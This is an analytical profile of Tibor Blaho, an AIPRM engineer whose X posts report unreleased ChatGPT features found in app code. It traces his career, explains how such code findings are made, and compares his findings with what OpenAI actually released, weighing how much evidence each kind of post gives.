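# Tibor Blaho: software developer at AIPRM and author of the X account @btibor91

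## His career as a developer, from link-analysis software to AIPRM

Tibor Blaho is a software developer in Vienna who works on AIPRM, a prompt-management tool and shared prompt library that people use through a ChatGPT browser extension. He posts on X as @btibor91. Technology news sites cite him because some of his posts report features that AI companies have written into their apps and websites but not yet announced.

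Before AIPRM, Blaho worked on software for search marketing. On the résumé site read.cv, he gives his employer as LinkResearchTools GmbH and lists the products he worked on by year: LinkResearchTools under 2011, Link Detox under 2012, the rebuilt "Smart" versions of both under 2018, and AIPRM under 2023. He gives no job titles and doesn't say which parts of the software he wrote.

Blaho doesn't say what the years stand for. LinkResearchTools went on sale as an online service in 2009, according to a Startups Magazine biography of the products' founder, Christoph Cemper. Blaho lists it under 2011, which is probably the year he started working on it. His years for Link Detox and AIPRM match the biography's, but his year for the Smart rebuild is one off from the biography's 2019. He may be dating the start of the work and Cemper the release. If Blaho did start in 2011, he had worked on Cemper's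 products for about twelve years by the time AIPRM appeared.

### What link-analysis software does

A search engine has to choose which of many thousands of pages on a subject to put first. The words on a page are weak evidence of its quality, because its owner can write anything there. Links from other people's sites are harder to arrange. PageRank, the formula that Google's founders published in 1998, therefore scores each page based on the pages that link to it. The formula divides each page's score among the pages it links to, so a link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score and few outgoing links.

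Search engine optimisation, or SEO, means moving a site up those results. Software such as LinkResearchTools collects a site's backlinks, the links that point to it, and estimates how much each one helps. A marketer can run the same analysis on competitors, find sites that link to several of them, and ask those sites for a link too. The software can also track change over time. Stephan Spencer, who interviewed Cemper in mid-2023 for Marketing Speak's *AI Prompts Are the New Source Code with Christoph Cemper*, singles out a LinkResearchTools measure called Link Velocity Trend, which shows a site's owner when the site is gaining new links more slowly than before.

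Many site owners had bought or planted links in bulk to raise their scores, and in 2012 Google's Penguin updates began ranking such sites lower. Cemper designed Link Detox that year, according to Startups Magazine, to find the harmful, or "toxic", links among a site's backlinks. The owner can then ask the linking sites to remove them or ask Google to ignore them.

All of this software gives the site's owner a list of things to do, but doesn't directly change Google's ranking. Google keeps the details of its ranking secret, so every score in such a tool is the vendor's own estimate, based on watching which sites rise and fall. Cemper told Marketing Speak that prompting a language model felt similar, because you could change the input a little and see what came back, as SEO people could with Google in 2003.

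### From LinkResearchTools to AIPRM

Cemper founded both businesses, and the same people built both products. AIPRM describes its software on the jobs site Built In as "Developed by the team of LinkResearchTools and URLinspector" (another of Cemper's products).

Cemper says in the interview that the team was using AI before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 it adopted GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, and started building some SEO functions for LinkResearchTools on the same kind of model but didn't finish them. By the start of January 2023, after ChatGPT came out, Cemper had dozens of text files full of prompts and was replacing the variable words by hand. The first version of AIPRM, released on 8 January, put ten of those prompts, all for SEO, inside the ChatGPT page. Cemper says it had 20,000 users three days later, and the team then built a database so that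 other people could add their own prompts.

On paper, AIPRM and LinkResearchTools are separate businesses. AIPRM is a company in the US state of Delaware, though Cemper told Spencer that everything runs out of Europe, with data centres in Germany. This probably explains why sources differ on Blaho's employer. His read.cv profile, which is undated but must be from 2023 or later because it includes AIPRM, lists his employer as LinkResearchTools GmbH. In the latest dated description of his job, published by the technology site Notebookcheck on 1 December 2025, Müller (2025), in *Leak*, calls him "Lead Engineer at AIPRM". He could be on the Austrian company's payroll while leading the engineering of the American company's product, or he could have moved from one to the other after he wrote the profile.

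PromptLoop's company directory page *What Does AIPRM Do?* names Blaho as one of AIPRM's three founders, but this claim deserves little weight without support from AIPRM or Blaho. Cemper's biography describes Cemper as founding AIPRM and mentions nobody else. Product Hunt's *AIPRM for SEO*, the launch page for the first version, lists Cemper as the only maker. Blaho himself lists AIPRM as a project. He may well have been there from the first weeks without being a founder.

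His profiles on read.cv and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, give his location as Vienna, Austria. *ChatGPT may receive advertising*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, calls him an "Austrian engineer", but this may mean only that he works in Austria, and neither profile gives a nationality. The GitHub profile adds little about his work, since the four projects it displays are all forks, or copies of other people's code: a mail-server kit, a list of companies with sensible hiring practices, an SEO checklist and a set of configurations for the text editor Neovim.

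### How AIPRM works

A browser extension is a small program that can change or add to the web pages a user opens. AIPRM's extension adds a searchable catalogue of prompt templates to the ChatGPT page, which otherwise offers little more than a box to type in. To use it, the user connects their OpenAI account to an AIPRM account. A prompt template is a stored instruction for a chatbot with blanks for the user to fill in.

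The catalogue's tabs include one for templates that AIPRM's staff have checked, which require a paid plan, one for templates from the public, and one for the user's own. The walkthrough in *What Is AIPRM?*, from the freelancing marketplace Upwork, uses the public tab. The user filters the list by topic, activity, votes or model, or searches it by keyword, then double-clicks a template to load it. The template's blank then appears as a field to complete.

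Upwork's example is a template that explains a web-development idea to beginners, with one blank, "[technology or concept]". The tester typed "Docker", a system for packaging programs so that they run the same way on different computers, and pressed send. If the stored text read "Explain [technology or concept] to a beginner. Define each term and finish with an example", the tool would replace the blank with "Docker" and send the whole instruction to ChatGPT, which would answer it like any typed message. Real templates can be much longer, and Cemper describes working with prompts of 20, 50 or 100 lines. Most of the tool's value is that the user can send ChatGPT a page of instructions by typing one word.

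According to the version history in Softpedia's *What's new in AIPRM for ChatGPT 1.1.9.17* (2023), AIPRM users could save, share, edit and vote on prompts by 4 February 2023, less than a month after launch. Menus for tone and writing style followed two weeks later. Templates can now have several blanks, some of them drop-down lists, and users can store a profile with a company's name and details so that every prompt includes them. At the end of June 2023, AIPRM launched a function that works outside ChatGPT. The user selects text on any web page, right-clicks, and runs a prompt on it. AIPRM also has a separate extension for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

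Users write most of the shared prompts, and each published prompt carries its author's name and a link. Cemper compares the library to Reddit, where readers vote posts up and down, with added blacklisting and a Google-style check for duplicate content. Votes help sort the prompts, but a popular one is not necessarily good for a given model, and Cemper concedes that many prompts give poor results when run on the wrong model. Even when a prompt's text stays the same, its answers can get worse or break after OpenAI changes the underlying model, which Cemper calls "prompt drift."

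Nearly all the figures for AIPRM's size come from the company. Cemper gave 1.6 million users in mid-2023. *KI für die Masse*, his undated slide deck for Vienna's chamber of commerce, lists about 2 million users, about 4,000 public prompts and about 20,000 paying customers, so roughly one user in a hundred paid. In its Chrome Web Store listing, last updated on 30 March 2026, AIPRM advertises "over 2 Million Users" and more than 4,500 prompts. The exception is Google's own counter on the same page, which shows 1,000,000 users. The totals may differ because Google counts Chrome users, while AIPRM may include other browsers or everyone who ever signed up. Even Google's figure makes AIPRM a widely used extension.

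### Why an extension's developer has to read other people's code

The AIPRM extension modifies the ChatGPT page, which OpenAI controls. When a user opens ChatGPT, the browser downloads OpenAI's code and builds the page from it, including the message box, the send button and the list of past chats. AIPRM's code then inserts its catalogue into the page and puts the finished prompt in the message box. It locates these places by names and positions that OpenAI chose for its own convenience, so if OpenAI renames or moves the message box, AIPRM's code may fail to find it. The extension can also break when OpenAI changes how the page exchanges data with its servers, even if the page looks the same.

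Part of AIPRM's interface stopped working when OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 16 September 2023. By the time Demirkol (2023) explained the problem two days later, in *Why is AIPRM for ChatGPT not working and is there a fix?*, AIPRM had released a repaired version. Microsoft Edge users got it automatically, but Chrome users had to download it from AIPRM's website and install it themselves. Other browser extensions also cause trouble because they alter the same page. AIPRM added protection against their code in February 2023 and still tells users to uninstall them.

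Cemper told Marketing Speak that a fix takes three weeks to reach everyone, during which the company keeps answering support questions about a problem it has already fixed. A developer in that position has good reason to check OpenAI's new code as soon as it appears, preferably before any change that would break the extension goes live.

That is possible because companies often ship a feature's code before they turn the feature on. Sending everyone one version of a program, with the unfinished parts switched off, is easier than maintaining many versions. The company can later switch a feature on from its own servers, for a few accounts at first and then for the rest, without anyone installing anything. Until then, users can't see the feature, but its text is already on their machines. A piece of this text, such as a button label or a feature's internal name, is called a code string, and anyone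 who opens the page's code in a browser can search for it.

Phone apps work in much the same way. The app arrives as a file that a person with the right tools can unpack and read. A company may also issue a beta build, a test version released before the general one, and comparing its text with the previous version's shows what is new. The beta build that Müller wrote about, version 1.2025.329 of ChatGPT for Android, contained the phrase "search ads" at a time when ChatGPT had no advertising.

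A code string is decent evidence that someone at the company has worked on a feature, or at least named it. It is much weaker evidence of what the company will release or when, since companies drop some of the features they try, and an internal name can mislead about what a feature does. Müller is suitably careful and treats the Android strings as technical groundwork, leaving open whether OpenAI would go ahead.

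Blaho's job may have made him good at finding such things. Keeping AIPRM working means watching OpenAI's code for changes, and work on LinkResearchTools had for years before that involved figuring out a closed system from the outside. This is an inference. Neither of Blaho's profiles connects the job with the posts, and Müller mentions the two together without claiming that one led to the other.

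## What @btibor91 posts and how it became a press source

Blaho posts what he finds by reading code and testing released products, and he also summarises news that other people broke. Journalists quote all three kinds of post from the same feed, so it helps to know which kind a story relies on.

### Code findings, tests and relayed news

A code finding is a post about text or options that Blaho found in an app or website before the company announced the feature. On 19 December 2023, for example, he posted a thread about unannounced ChatGPT features code-named "Sunshine". According to The Decoder's *"Project Sunshine" takes ChatGPT personalization to the next level*, he found them in the page's HTML code. The text described a ChatGPT that would learn from one chat to the next and remember a user's preferences. Users could change what it remembered by typing a message such as "Always write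 in Python", or turn the memory off. A separate "temporary chat" would stay out of the chat history, and OpenAI wouldn't train its models on it.

An X user called Jush had noticed this before Blaho, finding matching options in the ChatGPT menu in mid-November, probably because OpenAI had switched the feature on for a few accounts. Blaho found the same feature through the page's code, so the two reports are much stronger together than either is alone.

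Some of Blaho's code findings include screenshots of the unreleased feature. In November 2025 he posted screenshots of ChatGPT with an unreleased group-chat feature enabled. BGR's *ChatGPT Group Chat Feature Leaked* reproduces them without explaining how he got them. One common way to get such screenshots is to edit, in the browser, the server's message about which features the account has, so that hidden buttons appear. Screenshots made this way show what the company has designed, but not that it works, because anything that depends on the server may still fail.

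Code findings can also be hard for others to check later, because a company can delete a stray line in minutes and a screenshot may then be the only evidence left. In November 2023, another X user, Choi, reported a mention of an unreleased model, GPT-4 Turbo, that seemed to come from OpenAI's pricing site. Chris Smith of BGR tried to confirm it but couldn't see it on the public page.

Blaho's tests of released products don't have this problem, at least at first. In May 2025 he measured how much text ChatGPT would accept in one message with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 to outside developers as able to handle about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but ChatGPT's message box has its own limit. Anyone with access to the same models could have repeated the test by pasting in longer and longer texts until ChatGPT refused one. However, OpenAI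 can change the limit at any time, so the result holds only for the time of the test and the type of account he used. The limit also matters to AIPRM, whose extension sends long prompts through the same message box, though it's only a guess that this is why he measured it.

The rest of the posts relay news by summarising a company's announcement or another outlet's reporting. In March 2026, for example, Blaho summarised a report by The Information, a subscription news site, about an OpenAI code repository (a place to store program code and track changes to it). A summary like this is useful to people who don't subscribe, but it adds no evidence, and Blaho's record of finding text in apps has no bearing on whether the report was accurate.

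Press reports can blur the difference between what Blaho finds in code and what he summarises from other outlets. On 1 December 2025 the Australian trade magazine AdNews reported that OpenAI was working on advertising for ChatGPT. Its article, *ChatGPT testing advertising*, begins with strings Blaho found in a beta build of the Android app. A few paragraphs later it quotes him again, saying that OpenAI "is considering whether ChatGPT could show ads based on its memory". Code strings could not show what a company's managers are considering. The line seems to come from Blaho's 25 October summary of The Information's reporting. AdNews cites The Information directly for a count of former Meta employees at OpenAI, but attributes the line about memory only to Blaho, so a reader would naturally assume he had found evidence for it in the app, as he had with the strings.

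Blaho is sometimes one of two independent sources for a story. In January 2025, he found traces of Operator, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a computer, after The Information had reported that OpenAI wanted to launch it that month. TechBriefly's *OpenAI plans January launch for autonomous AI tool Operator* (2025) treats his findings as support for the date. They supported the claim that the tool existed, but were much weaker evidence for a January launch.

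### From second credit to main source

The earliest dated press mentions of Blaho's posts are from 6 November 2023, the day of OpenAI's first developer conference. In the days before, he and Choi had both posted about "Gizmo", an unreleased tool for making custom versions of ChatGPT. Choi's list of rumours about it is dated 2 November, and Blaho's first thread on it seems to be from the same day. On 5 November Blaho posted a video of the tool and listed what had changed: "Magic Maker" was now called "GPT Builder", the welcome message seemed to be gone, and the builder could now make profile pictures. BGR embedded this post in its story.

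In BGR's *ChatGPT's next big feature might let you make your own GPT-4 chatbot* (2023), Smith credits both Blaho and Choi but relies on Blaho for the detail. Blaho had shown that users could give the new chatbot a name, a description, instructions and files to consult, and could let it browse the web, make images and run code. Choi had supplied more claims, including prices for a team plan, but Blaho had a recording, and Smith gives video as the reason the story seemed credible: "we've already seen video demos, so we can believe the leaks".

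OpenAI launched the feature the same day. The company's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) describes custom versions of ChatGPT that combine instructions, extra knowledge and a choice of skills, which fits what Blaho had shown. The launch was also easy to predict, since a feature with a working interface on the eve of a developer conference was likely to appear there.

At first, journalists also found him on LinkedIn. BGR took its pictures of the builder from his page there, where he had also written a longer rundown. The Decoder credits LinkedIn for its video of the temporary chat. In the later stories on Operator, group chats and advertising, the outlets cite his X account.

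An online archive of technology headlines is the best guide to the following year. It first lists Blaho in September 2024, ten months after BGR's story, so it misses the start. Its count of articles peaked at five in the last quarter of 2024, and by March 2026 it had collected 43 of his posts.

These numbers are mainly useful for finding the original pages. Many of the 43 posts relay news, so the total doesn't show how many discoveries he made. It doesn't measure his audience either, because an archive of this kind includes only what it happened to pick up. The archive has five articles for its busiest quarter, but at least that many outlets covered a single post of his in January 2025.

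That post, dated 19 January, was about the hidden Operator options in ChatGPT's Mac app. TechCrunch, BGR, Dataconomy, TechBriefly and Tom's Guide ran stories on his findings, the clearest sign that he had become a regular source. In 2023 he had shared the credit with Choi and then with Jush, but this coverage centred on him.

He may still have been working from someone else's tip. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI may be able to control your PC for you soon* embeds his post, which starts with "Confirmed" and contains a link, possibly to another user's post. If so, this resembles the Sunshine thread, in which someone else noticed a feature first and Blaho then found it in the code. Much of his value to journalists may come from checking rumours, which is arguably more useful to them than discovering things.

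The Tom's Guide story also went far beyond what Blaho had found. He had reported two keyboard shortcuts, one to toggle Operator and one to force it to quit. Tom's Guide used these, and what rival companies' tools could do, to describe an assistant that might set up spreadsheets and book flights. The article is open about the guesswork, but someone who later remembers it as "Blaho's leak" will credit or blame him for predictions he didn't make.

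By November 2025, a single post by Blaho could supply enough material for a whole article. Nearly everything in BGR's story about group chats, from the invitation link to the typing indicator, comes from his screenshots and notes.

### What the press calls him

The press first identified Blaho by his job. On 6 November 2023, Business Insider India's *OpenAI may release 'GPT builder' option for ChatGPT subscribers soon* (2023) called him "an SEO tools developer". The story credits The Verge, which may be the source of the phrase. WinBuzzer's report of the same day called him "a developer involved in Search Engine Optimization instruments", which looks like a rewording of the same phrase. The label was accurate, given his years on LinkResearchTools, but it didn't explain why he would know anything about ChatGPT. A few weeks later, The Decoder gave a better description, calling him a web developer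 who works on AIPRM. It also said where in ChatGPT's code he had found the text, so readers could judge the claim without knowing his reputation.

In January 2025, press articles began to identify Blaho by his reputation for accurate leaks. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Operator might take over your PC soon* (2025) introduces him as a software engineer "known for accurately leaking upcoming AI products". TechBriefly used almost identical wording the same day, and Tom's Guide calls him "rather accurate at AI product leaks". None of the three cites an earlier example when introducing him.

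The likely common source is TechCrunch. BGR's *ChatGPT's AI-powered Operator agents may be released sooner than you think* (2025), published on the same day as the Dataconomy and TechBriefly stories, cites TechCrunch for Blaho's reputation for leaks. The other three outlets cite no source for it, but the similar wording makes it unlikely that each reached the same verdict by reviewing his old posts. Their agreement should count as little more than one opinion.

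BGR didn't need to borrow the label from TechCrunch. Smith, who also wrote this story, had reported on Blaho's GPT Builder video fourteen months earlier, on the day OpenAI launched the feature. Smith doesn't mention that report, which would have supported the label better than TechCrunch's use of it.

"Leaking" is also a slightly misleading word for what Blaho does, because it implies an insider passing on secrets. His code findings come from code that companies send to every user, and nothing in these stories suggests that he has a source inside OpenAI. Other people can look at the same code while it's there, which makes the findings easier to trust.

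By November 2025, BGR had changed its description of Blaho, calling him a "well-known AI enthusiast" who "routinely discovers unreleased AI features in ChatGPT and other products". It gave no examples to support "routinely", but it had published at least two earlier stories about his findings, so the word had some basis. "Enthusiast" doesn't convey that he builds ChatGPT software for a living.

Three weeks later, AdNews called him a "reverse engineer", someone who works out how a product is built by taking it apart. The term describes the work behind the Android finding rather than his job title, which Notebookcheck gave the same day as lead engineer at AIPRM. AdNews includes the app's version number and some of the strings, so readers can look at the evidence, as they could with The Decoder's description in 2023. The term doesn't fit the quotation about ads and memory later in the AdNews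 article, which had nothing to do with taking an app apart.

### Followers and origins

No dated follower count is on record for @btibor91, so the account's growth can be traced only through press citations. These show when journalists began using Blaho's posts and how prominently they credited him, but not how many people read the account. Blaho doesn't appear to have given an interview about how he started. Dated press mentions are scarce after March 2026, but that isn't enough to tell whether journalists had lost interest or he was posting less.

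## How his findings compared with what was released

The outlets that called Blaho accurate in January 2025 gave no examples, and most of the cases that could test the claim came later. Seven of his findings about ChatGPT are documented well enough to check. Five match something OpenAI later launched, and the outcomes of the other two are unknown.

| Finding | Blaho's post | OpenAI's launch | Gap |
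|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunshine" (memory) | 19 December 2023 | 13 February 2024 | 56 days |
| Operator | 19 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | 4 days |
| "Pineapple" | second half of 2025 | none known | – |
| "Golden Hour" (memory management) | undated | 15 October 2025 | unknown |
| Group chats | 1 October 2025 (code), 10 November 2025 (screenshots) | 13 November 2025 | 43 days, 3 days |
| Advertising | 29 November 2025 | 9 February 2026 | 72 days |
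| "Salute" | 17 January 2026 | none known | – |

### Operator

Much of the news about Operator was two months old when Blaho posted. On 13 November 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024) reported that OpenAI planned to release an agent called Operator in January as a research preview. One of its sources said the agent nearest completion was a tool that carries out tasks in a web browser.

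Blaho's new findings were a pair of keyboard shortcuts in the Mac app and some unpublished tables of test scores on OpenAI's website. He gets no credit for the name, the month or the basic idea. The shortcuts were a poor guide to the product, but the tables were a very good one.

The product announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) worked in its own remote browser, which US Pro subscribers could reach at operator.chatgpt.com. The shortcuts Blaho found, "Toggle Operator" and "Force Quit Operator", had suggested that it would run on the user's own Mac, and Tom's Guide had begged OpenAI not to leave out Windows users. The announcement doesn't mention the Mac app. OpenAI may have planned the shortcuts only as a quick way to open the web tool, or for a later version. In July 2025 it folded Operator into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" and said the separate site would close within weeks.

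Choi, the X user who had also posted about the GPT Builder in 2023, found better clues to the form of the release, including the operator.chatgpt.com address and a mention of an early research preview. TechCrunch found the same references on OpenAI's site, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Agent Tool Preview for Pro Plan Users*.

The tables were not placeholders, though Tech Edition had warned that they might be. The figures Dataconomy reported from them reappear in two documents OpenAI published on launch day, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) and *Operator System Card* (2025).

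| Test | Press account of the leak | OpenAI's published result |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld), Operator's model | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld), humans | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| Sign up with a cloud provider and start a virtual machine | 60% | 60% |
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | 10% | 10% |
| Tasks on imitation websites (WebArena) | below humans | 58.1%, humans 78.2% |
| Tasks on live websites (WebVoyager) | above humans | 87.0%, no human score |

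The only unresolved discrepancy is the human score for WebVoyager. OpenAI's table has a dash there, so either the company removed a number before publishing or someone misread the leaked version.

The numbers Blaho found were right, but the leak also left out what some of the tests were for. The Bitcoin and cloud figures come from a safety evaluation of whether the model could acquire money and computing power on its own, so a low score is reassuring. Without that context they were easy to misinterpret, and Dataconomy took them as signs that Operator struggled with things people find easy. OpenAI ran each task ten times, so 10% means one success. It attributed many of the failures to Operator misreading long random strings on the screen, such as wallet addresses. The launch-day trials are a better guide to everyday reliability. Operator built a shopping list in all ten attempts but managed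 a detailed house search in only three of ten.

### Group chats

Group chats are the best case for Blaho. His screenshots came on 10 November 2025, only three days before the launch, but he had been following the feature since 1 October, when he reported "Direct Messages", code-named "Calpico", in a beta build of the Android app. OpenAI had just added direct messages to its Sora video app, so BGR's *ChatGPT Leak Hints User-To-User DMs Are Coming Soon* treated the find as private messaging between users, and much of the article discussed whether OpenAI would encrypt the messages so that the company couldn't read them.

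That reading soon needed changing, because Blaho's post of 11 October on the next build he examined already uses "Direct Messages" and "Group Chats" side by side. *ChatGPT Android beta includes direct messaging* (Gülen, 2025) reproduces the post, which also lists settings for when the assistant should answer, and for renaming it or changing its personality. By November Blaho had found the buttons and menus in the web app.

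Most of what he listed matches OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). Users start a group chat from the top right of the screen, invite people with a link and find the chat in its own section of the sidebar. Each group can have its own instructions for ChatGPT. ChatGPT does not use personal memories in group chats, but web search, file uploads and image creation work there.

The differences are small. BGR had described a choice between ChatGPT answering automatically and answering only when someone mentions it. According to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT follows the conversation and decides when to reply, but always replies when mentioned. The announcement doesn't cover typing indicators, replies to particular messages or reporting a message, all of which were on Blaho's list. The product may have included them anyway, since launch posts rarely list every feature.

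Neither the strings nor the screenshots showed who would get the feature, and BGR said it was unclear whether users would have to pay. OpenAI began with a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, open to both free users and subscribers, and announced a worldwide expansion a week later.

The idea of group chats in ChatGPT was plausible, since Microsoft had added them to its Copilot assistant the month before, as VentureBeat's *ChatGPT group chats are here but not for everyone yet* points out. But Blaho's posts also described the sidebar section and the separate instructions, which readers could not have guessed from Microsoft's product.

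### Advertising, and who found it first

On 29 November 2025, Blaho posted strings from Android beta 1.2025.329, including "ads feature", "bazaar content" and "search ads carousel". The US test of ads began 72 days later.

OpenAI's interest in ads was already known. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads* lists the earlier signs: leaked forecasts of $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization", job postings for people to build an ads platform, and chief executive Sam Altman becoming more open to an idea he had once called a "last resort". The strings added evidence that work on ads had reached the app.

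Blaho's findings gave only a rough idea of what users would see. In *OpenAI plants testing ads in ChatGPT Android app*, TestingCatalog interpreted them as pointing to product displays in shopping and search queries, with the premium plans staying free of ads. That was a decent guess. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT‑ben megjelenő hirdetések tesztelése* (2026), the Hungarian edition of the company's announcement, the example is a labelled ad for an enchilada kit below an answer about planning a dinner. Ads went to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI chose which ads to show based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. The example shows one advertiser's product, not a carousel, and the word "bazaar" doesn't appear.

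The strings Blaho found did not include the use of past chats, the part of the system that raises the most obvious privacy questions. The advance warning of that came from The Information, which reported on ads and ChatGPT's memory.

Search Engine Land also cited a subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan who reported what looked like a live ad, an invitation to connect the fitness service Peloton. Pro had no ads when the test began in February, so this was probably something else.

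The same story credits TestingCatalog, a site that covers unreleased AI features, with spotting the strings. Engadget's *Code suggests that OpenAI may be close to introducing ads for ChatGPT* says Blaho discovered them first. Neither outlet explains how it decided whom to credit. TestingCatalog's own article doesn't say who found them.

Both may have found the strings independently, since people who regularly unpack beta builds often open the same file within hours of each other. The times of their posts would show who published first, but not who looked first or whether one copied the other. Whether one copied the other matters more than who gets the credit, because a copied find adds no evidence that the strings were real.

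Blaho's other findings raise the same problem, because articles that name only him can make him seem to work alone more than he does. Radu Oncescu, another researcher, reported user profiles with pictures and display names in ChatGPT's Android beta, and the group chats OpenAI launched ask new members for a name, a username and a photo. In one post on 11 October, Blaho shared a picture of a direct-message icon and credited another user with an "h/t" (hat tip), along with what looks like a time in a video. BGR's account of the picture doesn't mention that user and says the picture came from a beta build.

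### The less settled code names

OpenAI announced the memory feature from Blaho's "Sunshine" thread eight weeks after he posted it, in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024).

"Golden Hour" was a later addition to the same system. Blaho noticed the name in the web app and linked it to "Automatic Memory Management", according to Geekflare's *New ChatGPT ‘Golden Hour’ Feature Spotted*. At the time, ChatGPT kept a list of saved facts about each user, who had to delete some when the list filled up. On 15 October 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT manage the list itself, for Plus and Pro users on the web. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI prepares automatic memory management for ChatGPT* gives "golden hour" as the internal name for this feature, so Blaho was right to link the two.

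Geekflare had expected the system to discard some memories. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* explains that the system erases nothing and only moves less relevant facts down the list. Geekflare's story has no date, so it is unclear how far ahead of the release Blaho was. A change to OpenAI's help pages also revealed the feature shortly before release.

"Pineapple" is the weakest of the seven cases. Geekflare's *New “Pineapple” Feature Spotted in ChatGPT Web App* credits Blaho with the find but only guesses that the tool involved follow-ups or workflows. The best clue to the article's date is its mention of a recent GPT-5 setting for how long the model thinks. No later product is known to have carried the name, but OpenAI may still have released the feature, since companies usually replace code names before launch. The description is so vague that almost any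 new feature could be Pineapple.

On 17 January 2026, Blaho posted about a line in the web app that describes "Salute": "Create tasks with file uploads and track their progress in Salute". Botcrawl's *ChatGPT Salute Turns ChatGPT Into a Task and Workflow Platform* notes that there were no screenshots and no timeline. But it also lists as confirmed that tasks would outlast a single chat, which is a guess from the words "track their progress", and it calls Salute a working system, which a line of text can't establish. Windows Report's *OpenAI Tests New ChatGPT Task and Workflow Features Behind the Scenes*, citing Bleeping Computer, put a possible rollout "in the coming weeks", but nothing in the line supports a date.

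What happened to Salute is unclear. By late October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mentioned usage allowances on some paid plans for something called Work. Salute may have become Work, or the two may be unrelated.

### What the strings could and couldn't show

The code strings Blaho found were good evidence that work was under way. In all five cases with a known outcome, they referred to a real product.

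Strings were worse at predicting the form a product would take. The shortcuts were for the Mac, but Operator appeared on a website, and "Direct Messages" led BGR to write about the wrong kind of chat. The finds that best predicted the product were test tables ready for publication and screenshots of a nearly complete interface, which were the closest to finished. An isolated label such as "bazaar content" is much harder to interpret.

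None of the strings included a release date. Even Bloomberg's source, who had heard OpenAI's plans, was only partly right about timing. The source correctly expected Operator in January but also expected a version for outside developers that month. At launch, OpenAI said only that the developer version would come "soon".

Because strings in code don't give a release date, a prediction based on one is also very hard to prove wrong. If Salute hasn't appeared after a year, it may still be coming, or it may be part of something else. "Accurate" can therefore mean that Blaho correctly reports what is in the code or that he correctly predicts what OpenAI will release. He seems reliable about what is in the code, and the Operator figures are strong evidence of that. OpenAI decides which features to release, so whether they ship is little evidence of how good he is at finding them.

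### Why these cases give no accuracy rate

Five out of seven can't be treated as Blaho's overall success rate, because these are only the cases journalists wrote about. Journalists prefer big features that look nearly ready, which are also the ones most likely to ship. Suppose Blaho posted 40 code findings in a year and OpenAI released 20 of the features. If the press covered ten of the 40 and nine of those came out, his success rate in press coverage would be 90%, while his actual rate would be 50%. The real numbers are unknown. The cases also stop in January 2026, so they can't be used to judge whether he has become more or less reliable since.

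A fair count would include every code finding he posted in a fixed period, even those he later deleted, but exclude relayed news and tests of released products. The person counting would record what each post claimed before checking what happened, and set a deadline of perhaps a year. OpenAI's dated release notes could then settle many of the outcomes. Renamed features would need a rule agreed in advance, because a generous judge could otherwise match nearly any finding to some released feature.

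The count should also record what was already public on the day of each post. Anyone who had read Bloomberg in November 2024 could have correctly predicted Operator's January launch without opening the app. A useful comparison would be with someone who guessed OpenAI's next features from the news alone. If Blaho's posts were no more accurate than those guesses, his record would mostly reflect how much of OpenAI's plans had already leaked.
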